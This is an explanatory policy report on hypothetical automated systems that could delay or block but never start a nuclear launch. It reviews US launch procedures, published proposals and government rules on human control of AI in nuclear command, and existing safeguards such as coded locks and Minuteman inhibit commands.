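# Automated systems that can delay or block nuclear use but never start it

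## What is a system that can stop a nuclear launch but not start one?

Veto-only automation can question, delay or block a nuclear launch but cannot order or carry one out. It would be part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. Most public argument about computers and nuclear weapons concerns machines that could launch them. There is little dispute about that case, and Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch. Few people have specified in any detail a system that could only stop a launch.

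The one-way limit itself is easy to state. Suppose a launch needs a valid order (O), action by the crews (C) and the absence of a veto (V):

launch = O and C and not V

Switching V on can stop a launch, but switching it off cannot start one, because O and C still have to come from people. The practical effect of such a switch would depend on where it sits in the launch process. The United States has the best-documented process.

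### From warning to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, the president needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The rest of the chain of command exists to inform the president and carry out the decision.

In an incoming attack, satellites with infrared sensors are the first to detect a missile, picking up the heat of its engines almost as soon as it leaves the ground. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars detect the missile later, in mid-flight. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) puts this second detection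 at roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site.

Officers then have to decide what the data mean. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this work into surveillance (collecting sensor reports), correlation (combining them with intelligence), warning (checking that the data are valid, partly by voice calls to the sensor sites) and assessment (judging how likely it is that an attack is in progress). Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, make an assessment more credible. The assessment still depends partly on the NORAD commander's judgement. Software already does some of the early work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and send the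 result to human operators for validation.

If the threat looks credible, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference call, and in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president at once. When the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The STRATCOM commander would probably explain the options, which are also in a book of prepared plans inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide always carries near the president. The president can choose a plan, ask for a new one if time permits, or wait. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that there would be less than ten minutes for all of this.

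To give an order, the president first proves his or her identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The command center then turns the order into an encrypted message. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is only about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate it and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with sealed ones from their own safes, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can disarm or recall them after launch.

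The president can also start the chain when no attack is under way. The steps are the same, but without the time pressure of an attack, the people in the chain have room to act differently. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received such a call should say that the command needs more information and call a conference of senior advisers, rather than refuse or simply comply. The human chain therefore already contains a kind of soft veto, but it is informal and depends on which officer takes the call.

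### Positive and negative control

Every nuclear state wants both positive control, the assurance that its weapons will be used when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that they will not be used by accident or without proper orders. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this pair the "always/never" requirement and describe the two as outcomes in opposition to each other.

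*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) gives two examples of the conflict between responding quickly and preventing an unwanted launch. Leaders who fear that an enemy will kill them or cut their communications can, in advance, give lower-level commanders the ability to fire. The force can then respond faster, but there are fewer layers of authorisation to prevent an unwanted launch. Leaders who fear an unwanted launch can instead put heavy oversight on every step. That slows the response and gives an enemy a better chance of success in a quick strike on the arsenal or the leadership.

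A simple calculation gives the same result. In an invented example, five checks in a row each pass 99 per cent of valid orders and 10 per cent of invalid ones, and their errors are independent. Together they let through one invalid order in 100,000. They also stop about one valid order in twenty, although each check alone stops only one in a hundred. The errors of real checks are less independent, so the gain in negative control is smaller than in this example. Veto-only automation is one more such check. It can add to negative control, but it also takes time and causes false stops, meaning holds or blocks applied to valid orders.

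### Which launches would it stop?

An unauthorised launch is one attempted without a valid order from the proper authority. Arceneaux describes a commander who deliberately bypasses the chain of command, or who fires without asking because enemy forces are about to overrun the position. Accidental use, through mishandling or bad design, involves no decision. American safeguards concentrate on both dangers. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, traces past reforms, including the president's sole authority, to the fear of rogue commanders and of mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. Knight-Boyle judges the chance of a launch with no presidential order to be extremely low because of locks, codes and keys that several people must turn together. Another automated barrier would probably add little protection against unauthorised launch, at least in the United States.

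None of that stops a mistaken launch, which the proper authority orders because of false information, such as a false alarm. The codes are genuine and the crews follow their training. Authentication confirms who sent the order but not whether the warning behind it was true. Lin recalls the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. A realistic tape supplies the same sensor data as a real attack, so only someone looking beyond the sensors could have recognised the error.

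A president may also deliberately give a valid order that other people think unwise, such as a first strike when the country is in no immediate danger. The information behind such an order may be accurate. A president who had acted on a false alarm would want the order cancelled after learning the facts, but one who had chosen a first strike would confirm it. A system that only supplies facts and time can therefore help prevent mistaken launches. Stopping a determined president would require a system that also removes the president's power to override it.

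An unwise order therefore raises a question of authority as well as of error. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to bring any launch order from Nixon to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, for approval. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would have had no obligation to obey him. A machine that blocked unwise orders would make this kind of check permanent, and whoever wrote its rules would hold a share of the president's power without anyone having voted for it. Some members of Congress want to limit that power by law in the case of a first strike, and in a poll that Dumbacher cites, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The essay *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* argues against such limits because approval by Congress or military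 lawyers would add complexity and dangerous delay. Officers must already refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Better sensors or software would not settle any of these disagreements, because they are not technical.

### Four strengths of veto

The mildest form is a flag, which warns that something looks wrong but does not stop the launch process. The formula above omits flags because they can affect a launch only through the people who read them. A flag could appear almost anywhere, including on the warning teams' screens, in the president's briefing, or on a crew's console.

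A hold is an automatic pause of fixed or open length, after which the process resumes or lapses. It makes most sense after the president gives the order and before the command center sends it out. An earlier hold, on the warning itself, would use up the president's time to think. A later hold, after crews receive the message but before they turn the keys, would give the extra minutes to people who cannot see the warning data and could do little except wait for a cancellation.

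A reconfirmation demand blocks a launch order until an authorised person repeats or confirms it. It fits best at the command center, right after the identity check, while the president is still on the line. At a missile base or aboard a submarine, it would need a new link to a leader who might be dead by then.

A block is a stop that the person giving the order cannot lift alone. It could act in the command center, by withholding the unlocking codes, or at the weapon. A block in the Pentagon alone would leave other routes open, because the United States keeps airborne command posts in case the fixed ones are lost, and one type of aircraft can launch land-based missiles itself. A block at every missile would cover all the routes, but it would add much more equipment that could fail and would be farthest from the evidence about whether an attack is real.

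The stronger forms also involve more sensitive parts of nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists situation monitoring and force direction as separate ways AI could enter these systems. Force direction is the function that turns decisions into action by the forces. A flag can be limited to monitoring, but a hold, a reconfirmation demand or a block has to involve force direction, as would a fully automated launch authority.

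Two systems with the same label can behave very differently, because the label leaves open choices such as how long a stop lasts and who can perform the override, the procedure by which people set aside a hold or block. The override could belong to the president, a second official, or the crew. A ten-minute hold that the president can easily end is close to a flag. If the hold has no time limit and only a committee can end it, it is effectively a block.

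The designer must also decide what happens when the time runs out. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes an option called "decide under attack", which works much like a hold, except that the president would choose it, not a machine. The president would order retaliation with a delay of a few hours and could cancel it if the alarm proved false. If the president died in the meantime, the strike would go ahead. If the order were instead canceled unless the president confirmed it, an enemy would have a reason to kill the president during the delay, because doing so would stop the strike.

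The machine may also fail or lose its link. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019) distinguishes forces that "fail safe", and so cannot fire when they lose contact with the central leadership, from forces that "fail deadly" and still can. The paper is about delegating weapons to commanders, but a veto presents the same choice on a smaller scale. If the veto allows launches when it fails, a power cut removes the protection, but if it blocks them, a broken cable can disable the deterrent.

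### Five incoming missiles

Suppose satellites report five missiles heading for the United States. Radars have not yet had time to detect them, and no crisis is under way. After a hurried briefing, the president orders launch under attack, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the attack destroys those missiles. Knight-Boyle allows for a decision before the radars have reported. The veto software compares the order with the warning data and finds that only one type of sensor supports it.

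A flag shows the president and the officers in the conference that radar has not confirmed the warning. If the president has already considered this, or does not absorb it, the order goes out as before. The flag does not delay the response to a real attack, but a false alarm leads to nuclear war unless somebody acts on the flag.

A five-minute hold keeps the order in the command center while the radars search for incoming missiles. If they find none, the president can cancel the order. If they find five missiles, the order proceeds five minutes late. The difficult case is when the check produces no result because a radar is out of service or the conference line has dropped. The outcome then depends on the system's default. If the default is to proceed, the missiles launch on the original evidence; otherwise the president's order lapses.

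Requiring the president to reconfirm a launch order adds only seconds if the president repeats it at once, as a president who believes the warning well might. The requirement would catch a misunderstood instruction or a decision the president already regrets. It would catch the false alarm only if the president learned something new between the two orders, so its value depends mostly on what the system shows alongside the request.

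Under a block, the unlocking codes stay in the command center until radars confirm the attack or a second official, such as the secretary of defense, agrees to the launch. If the alarm is false and the official keeps refusing, no missile is launched, even if the president insists. If the attack is real, the block wrongly prevents a launch until someone reaches the official, and Knight-Boyle notes that any of the president's top advisers might be unreachable in such an emergency. Five warheads could gravely damage the means of ordering a reply, though they could not destroy all American land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Winnefeld warns that even a small strike could threaten the command system and the president in person.

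### The intuitive case for one-way power

Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. If there is no attack and the president doesn't launch, the result is a close call. If the attack is real and the president launches promptly, the result is a war nobody wanted, but the system has worked as its builders intended. The result is a disaster if the president launches on a false alarm or fails to respond to a real attack because of uncertainty.

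The argument for a machine that can only stop launches starts from the fact that people can often correct a wrongly delayed launch by launching later, at least from submarines, but cannot correct a wrong launch. Existing policy already lets a president "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the surviving forces. Dumbacher writes that this wait gives time to understand events and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, though any nuclear explosion on US territory would still be a catastrophe. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that a lag in responding also leaves room for diplomacy and de-escalation.

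A rough inequality shows how much the argument needs. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, M the harm done by launching on a false warning, and D the extra harm done by delaying the response to a real attack. Delay is the better choice when

(1 − p) × M > p × D

At even odds, M only has to exceed D. If the president is 90 per cent sure of the attack, M has to be more than nine times D. D may be small enough even then if the submarine force is secure and the chain of command survives, but it is no longer small if the delay prevents any response. The inequality also treats p as fixed, but an enemy who expected the delay to prevent retaliation might be more willing to attack.

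The case for letting a system stop a launch but not start one therefore assumes that stopping is always safer. That holds as long as the blocked message is an order to attack, and the president, the communications and enough weapons survive to correct a mistaken stop. But the NC3 network also carries orders to end nuclear operations, and blocking one of those would prolong a war.

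## Who has proposed such systems, and what do governments' rules say about them?

The public proposals closest to veto-only automation describe systems that only give advice, or that keep unauthorized people and programs away from the weapons. None specifies a machine that could delay or block a president's launch order, with a trigger, a time limit and an override. Official policies on AI and nuclear weapons mainly address machines that might start a nuclear war. Whether they also cover a machine that prevents one depends on how broadly one reads a few phrases.

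### From advice to tripwires

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposed an algorithm that would look for evidence that a warning of attack is false and present it to decision-makers. It would consider more than the technical data when testing an alert, and its developers would train it on past false alarms and failures. In a nuclear crisis, leaders and officers have too much information and too little time, and they fear causing mass death by mistake. Engineers have reduced the overload by automating much of the warning system, but Sankaran argues that this does little about the fear. Automation also narrows the leader's role. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

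The algorithm would only give advice, which makes it a flag. Sankaran models it on people who have doubted warnings, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported an alert of incoming American missiles as false. Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and software could give a leader the same reason for doubt.

Sankaran's other example fits the proposal less well. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983, although some Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. A declassified review called his decision fortunate but ill-informed. The Soviet alert was real, so an algorithm built to detect false warnings would have confirmed it and might have weakened the case for restraint.

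Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons, mainly by helping to decide who gets near them. The US military continuously evaluates people with nuclear duties for problems such as financial trouble, drug misuse and security violations. AI could search the many incoming records and flag items for a human reviewer. It could also help recognise authorised people at an entrance, for example by their walk. The screening tool would only flag concerns, but an automatic door that stayed shut would be a kind of block. Both guard against unauthorised launch by checking the people around the weapons, but neither would prevent a mistaken launch.

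Lin also lists conditions that make nuclear uses of AI less risky, and a launch veto meets few of them. The stakes should be low, and people should have time to review the output and a clear truth to check it against. A veto would act on the most serious order a government can give, with minutes for review and perhaps no way to check its output with certainty until the warheads arrive or fail to arrive. It could do better on two other conditions, that the rest of the system keeps working without the AI and that people have an independent way to limit the damage when it fails. Whether it meets them depends on the override and on what happens when the veto breaks down.

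In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with more than 60 people from government, industry and research, whose most consistent worry was speed. The roundtable's report warns that faster systems can make institutions brittle if they use up the time needed for judgment, communication and correction. It treats keeping the option of restraint as a policy aim in its own right, and suggests avoiding designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis.

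This is the best public argument for the purpose of a hold, but it does not propose one. The panelist who praised slowness was describing diplomacy and other human channels, where the delay comes from people talking to each other. A machine that adds five minutes does not by itself get people talking. The report's policy options include limits on AI and better testing, but not a machine-imposed delay. Winnefeld's delayed response also leaves the delay to the president.

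The proposal closest to an automated block comes from Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) called on nuclear-armed states to put automated "tripwires" into their command systems that would disallow any action leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. For example, he wants the algorithms that assist early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority.

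A tripwire of this kind would stop software that acted on its own, but not a mistaken launch ordered by a president, because the order is itself human approval. The tripwire makes sure that the order and the crews' actions come from people, but it does not add a veto over them. Kimball worries about irrational behaviour by the few leaders who can order nuclear use. His remedies for the wider danger are political and include moving away from plans for prompt retaliation.

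### Keeping AI out, or using it for speed

Many experts want machines kept well away from the launch decision. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. He points out that an error in one system can spread to connected systems, and that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. These objections also apply to an automated veto, because corrupted data could produce false reassurance as well as false alarms.

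*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, takes a narrower position and advises against using AI for automated retaliatory launch. A veto-only system would be consistent with that advice. It would fit less easily with Shanahan's rule, because delaying a launch interrupts the execution of an order.

Keeping machines out of the decision does not remove the risk of mistaken launch. Discussing the pledges of human control, an article in War on the Rocks, an outlet for defence analysts, argues that preventing an AI from taking over the weapons does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches. Petrov's false alarm arose in a system where people made the decisions. The case for excluding AI is therefore a strong argument against automated launch, but it does not settle whether a machine could help the people who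 remain in charge.

US Strategic Command wants AI largely for speed. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the technology subordinate to human authority. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writes that software could speed up warning by combining sensor readings with data from past missile launches and intelligence on an enemy's readiness. He expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with that of the present semi-automated system.

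Faster warning is compatible with slower decisions. If software completes an assessment two minutes sooner, the president has two more minutes to think, and a hold could leave that time for another radar check. The benefit disappears if officers expect a quicker order because the assessment came sooner. Long's paper and the roundtable's warning about speed therefore conflict mainly over how people would use the time saved.

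### What the official texts reserve for people

Governments usually promise to keep a human "in the loop". Under a 2012 US definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if a person must select the target and authorise the attack. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can attack without that approval but the person can step in to stop it. Veto-only automation reverses this second arrangement, because people run the process and the machine can step in to stop it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds a broad but loose consensus for human control among seven nuclear-armed states, but no agreed definitions for nuclear operations.

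The table compares the main texts. Most of the wording comes from that factsheet. Kimball quotes the UN resolution, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes the Senate bill.

| Text | What it reserves for people | Does it reach a machine that can only stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons, at all times | Probably, if the machine can defeat a political leader's order |
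| British, French and US working paper, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Probably, since a decision against use also concerns employment |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" use | Probably, but the reach of "terminate" is unclear |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
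| US defense authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control and oversight of command systems that contain AI, which should not "autonomously initiate decisions" on use | The demand for oversight does, but the ban on initiating does not |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate or terminate" use | Probably, as in the 2022 review |
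| Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon | No |

The Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, is unusual because it explicitly covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The review concerns the president's decisions to terminate use, and a machine veto is not a presidential decision, so the review does not clearly forbid a machine from stopping a launch without a human, though it seems to at first sight. The military doctrine that Shanahan summarises also lists termination separately from execution, which suggests that termination means ending an operation already under way. On that reading, a stop before the first missile leaves would not count as termination, but a stop between two waves of missiles might.

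The word "terminate" has a clearer consequence for orders to cease fire. A system that automatically delayed or discarded such an order would interfere with the president's decision to end nuclear use. To comply with the review, a veto system would have to recognise these orders and let them through.

Other governments use more general language. Russia's report to the 2026 treaty conference gives human judgment a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", and India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would stay under human control. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for human control over all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". Pakistan supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges nuclear-armed states to endorse it. These statements could cover a machine that stops a launch, but they are too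 general to show that anyone had one in mind.

### Which of these texts are in force?

None of the international statements is a treaty. The 2022 review came from the Biden administration, but the Trump administration retained the review's central promise in the May 2026 report. The new version drops the phrase "all actions critical to", so it is slightly less explicit about the steps before and after the decision. The Pentagon is revising its guidance on nuclear use through a Nuclear Strategy Review, which the Arms Control Association (2026) expects to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes.

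The Biden-Xi statement has had little visible effect. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement. The same month, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Any stricter promise about software would be hard to verify.

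General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-armed states to publish their own policies. A broader 2025 resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges on military AI that Kimball calls inconclusive. The United States has promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI since 2023. The first draft asked governments to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

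Section 1638 is a statement of policy in American law that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions. Some members of Congress want a firmer ban. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. Despite its title, the bill concerned launches by AI, not AI that blocks launches. It did not become law.

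The Senate Armed Services Committee has put a similar ban into its defense bill for fiscal 2027. The bill had left committee by 19 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The text quoted by the Arms Control Association covers only decisions to initiate a launch or detonation, so a veto would not violate it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the ban more broadly, as forbidding the military to use AI "to decide if a nuclear weapon should be deployed", which could include a decision to refuse. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

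President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security is the newest of the American policies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt AI faster and requires their systems to be reliable and controllable. It replaces a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex, so unpublished rules on nuclear command may exist.

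The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The existing directive dates from 2023 and, according to the Department of Defense's summary, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update. The definitions would need a larger change to cover a veto system, since a system that prevents force is not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

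### Would a flag, a hold or a block comply?

The American formula of 2022 and 2026 is the most demanding test because it covers both informing and executing the president's decision. A flag is part of informing, and it complies most clearly if an officer checks it or the president sees it beside the evidence that produced it. Lin describes how weak the formula can be here. A fully automated chain could run from the sensors to a confident recommendation, and a human would still be in the loop because the leader makes the final choice, even with no other information. The same problem would arise if Sankaran's algorithm became the president's only source on whether an alarm was false.

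A reconfirmation demand complies easily, because it adds a human action to the process.

A hold is harder to classify. The machine starts the pause without human approval, so on a strict reading no human is in the loop for that step. On a looser reading, the president gave the order and can end the pause, so remains in control. If the order goes out automatically when the pause expires, a timer has triggered the last stage of a launch, though only because a president ordered it. If the order instead lapses, the machine has cancelled a presidential decision. A designer could avoid both problems by having an officer, with the president on the line, release or cancel the order when the pause ends.

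A block is the least likely to comply with the formula. The formula requires "a human" without specifying which one, so a block that the secretary of defense can lift literally keeps a human in the loop. But the formula is about executing the president's decisions, and this block would let someone else prevent one from being carried out. A block that lifts only when radar data meet a program's criteria involves no human, so it complies only if the formula applies solely to machines that move a launch forward.

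Section 1638 is easier to satisfy. It protects the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a launch, and every form of veto keeps that requirement. Its literal text does not guarantee that a launch order will result in a launch.

Existing US policy wording therefore leaves room for a system that flags an order, requires reconfirmation, and imposes a hold that the president can lift. A system that could block an order the president insisted on would require a new policy, and probably a new law.

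### A machine block and the president's authority

The larger obstacle to automated blocking is the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. American doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, defines nuclear command and control as the exercise of authority by the president "as the chief executive and head of state". The White House's memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. That chain does not include software, so software could stop an order only with authority that a person had given it.

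The president could give an automated system the authority to block a launch order. Suppose a president directs that no launch order may leave the command center until radar confirms an attack, and then, during an alarm, orders a launch without confirmation. The officers have two conflicting instructions from the same person. If the new order prevails at once, the block only required the president to confirm the order again. If the old instruction prevails, someone must be entitled to enforce it against the president, and under sole authority nobody is. A later president could also withdraw the directive.

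Congress could try to create such a power by law, for example by requiring a second official's consent and having the machine enforce that requirement. The dispute would largely be the existing one over whether Congress may limit the president's command of nuclear forces. The software would also raise questions about who sets the level of evidence that lifts the block and who may change the program later. So far, Congress has instead protected the human execution of the president's decisions from interference by AI, in section 1638.

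A hold that the president can end at any moment leaves the final decision with the president, which avoids this conflict but offers less protection. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which suggests that any AI veto would need a human override. The definition does not specify who should hold that override, and requiring anyone else's agreement would end the president's sole authority.

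## Which existing nuclear safeguards can stop a launch but not start one?

Since the early 1960s, American nuclear forces have used safeguards that can block the use of a weapon but cannot start a launch. Coded locks keep weapons unusable until someone enters the correct code. Sensors keep a warhead from arming until they detect the conditions of flight. In the Minuteman force, which operates the US land-based missiles, one crew can stop another crew's attempt to launch. These safeguards don't evaluate whether a launch is justified, and their designers limited them so that they would not obstruct a valid order.

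### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, writes that it should keep out enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. The locks were originally meant to keep out allies, because some American weapons in Europe were assigned to allied forces. A weapons designer cited by Bellovin said the locks should be extremely hard to bypass.

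In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which ranked four possible aims by technical difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single deranged person. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, the third was to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat, and the hardest was to make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner expected the available locks to stop a deranged person and deter troops from unauthorised use. Full protection against theft would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

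The main lock was an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the number, including the officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before. The government could also release the numbers to units in the field if circumstances demanded it. The same hardware can therefore be a strict lock or a nominal one, depending on who has the number.

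A permissive action link blocks the crew, who cannot unlock it alone, but not the president, whose launch order carries the unlocking code. Wiesner thought the code could be sent wherever a launch order could, so the lock would need no separate channel. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises nuclear use. It argues that the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that conflicts with tight control.

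Submarines had no full equivalent until much later. According to Knight-Boyle, crews kept some technical ability to launch after losing contact with the national leadership until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine missiles. Coded locks conflict with positive control most sharply at sea, because a submarine that has lost communications cannot receive an unlocking code.

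### Sensors that wait for flight

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists environmental sensors and coded locks among the main technical safeguards. The sensors check whether a warhead has gone through the physical conditions of its intended use. For a missile warhead, these could include long acceleration by the rocket engines and sharp deceleration on re-entry into the atmosphere. A warhead that falls off a truck or burns in a hangar does not go through that sequence.

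The sensors are one of several barriers inside the weapon. Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* describes a sealed region around the critical parts, which admits only distinct signals. One signal comes from the coded lock and shows that an authority above the crew intends to use the weapon (A). Another carries the crew's own arming and firing commands (C). The sensors supply a further signal when they detect the expected flight (F):

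detonation requires A and C and F

The sensors can withhold signal F, but supplying it does not detonate the weapon. Engineers give such signals unusual patterns, so a fire or short circuit is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

The sensors can stop a detonation but not a launch, because they work only once the missile is in the air. They also do not protect against a mistaken launch, since a missile fired because of a false alarm flies as designed and its sensors let the warhead arm. Their strength is that they rely on physical evidence that neither the president nor the crew supplies. A launch veto that checked for radar confirmation would apply the same principle before launch.

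Locks and sensors keep the weapon unusable until the right signal arrives, so if the device breaks or loses its link, the weapon will usually not work. With the veto described at the start of this report, by contrast, the launch goes ahead unless something sends a stop signal. The Minuteman force uses both arrangements.

### How Minuteman crews vote

The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles on duty, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. They are organised into squadrons of 50, and each squadron has five underground launch centres staffed by two officers each. Adkins explains in *ICBM Command and Control* that buried cables connect the centres and silos, so any centre can monitor and command any missile in its squadron.

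Crews launch a missile in two steps. They first enable it, which an officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol, and then send the command to fire. Both officers in a launch centre have to turn their keys and switches at the same moment to produce a single launch vote. At Delta One, a former launch centre that is now a museum, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The missiles need a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

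Requiring two votes makes it harder for one crew to launch without orders, while setting the requirement no higher than two makes it harder for crews to obstruct a valid order. As Knight-Boyle notes, all six officers in three crews could refuse and the missiles would still launch, because the two remaining crews could supply the votes. If one officer in each of four centres refused, only one centre could vote, but an aircraft could still provide the other vote.

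### How one centre can stop another

The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) require that, in normal operation, at least two centres be able to monitor every missile in the squadron and veto its launch by sending an inhibit command. A crew that sees signs of an enable or launch command, but has received no authenticated order, must begin the inhibit procedure immediately. If a missile cannot respond to an inhibit command and has not already shut itself down, someone must lock it in a safe position by hand.

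Missile crews test the inhibit command, which vetoes a launch, every day. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), which draws on the recollections of a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, reports that this test uses the real code to confirm that the missile responds to it. The daily enable test uses a dummy code to avoid arming the missile. If the dummy code arms it anyway, the guidance system shuts down, which effectively prevents launch. The inhibit command does not work on a missile with a dead guidance system, though such a missile presumably cannot fly to a target either.

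The 1996 rules also require a "one-vote timer" that delays a single launch command long enough for other centres to notice and inhibit it. The minimum delay was 30 minutes for most of the force, and six hours for a Minuteman variant that used radio as a backup to its less redundant cables.

The rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out. A time limit on objections would make little sense if a single vote could never take effect, so an unopposed vote probably took effect when the time ran out. That would let the last surviving centre retaliate after an attack had destroyed the others. An officer told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves", which would then be true only while other crews were there to object. If this reading is correct, the timer delayed a launch that would go ahead unless somebody intervened, making it the existing safeguard most similar to the automatic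 hold discussed in this report. But it applied to a lone crew's vote, whereas an automatic hold on a presidential order would delay the whole force.

Wiese reports that several launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch with the inhibit command. Without this override, one disloyal or mistaken crew could disable 50 missiles. Wiese does not describe the mechanism, but the voting rules suggest that an inhibit command can stop a launch backed by one vote but not by two or more. The table combines the accounts.

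| Situation | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| One crew votes to launch without an order, and other crews are watching | The others inhibit the command, and the missiles stay in their silos |
| The order is valid, several crews vote to launch, and one crew inhibits | The crews voting to launch override the inhibit command |
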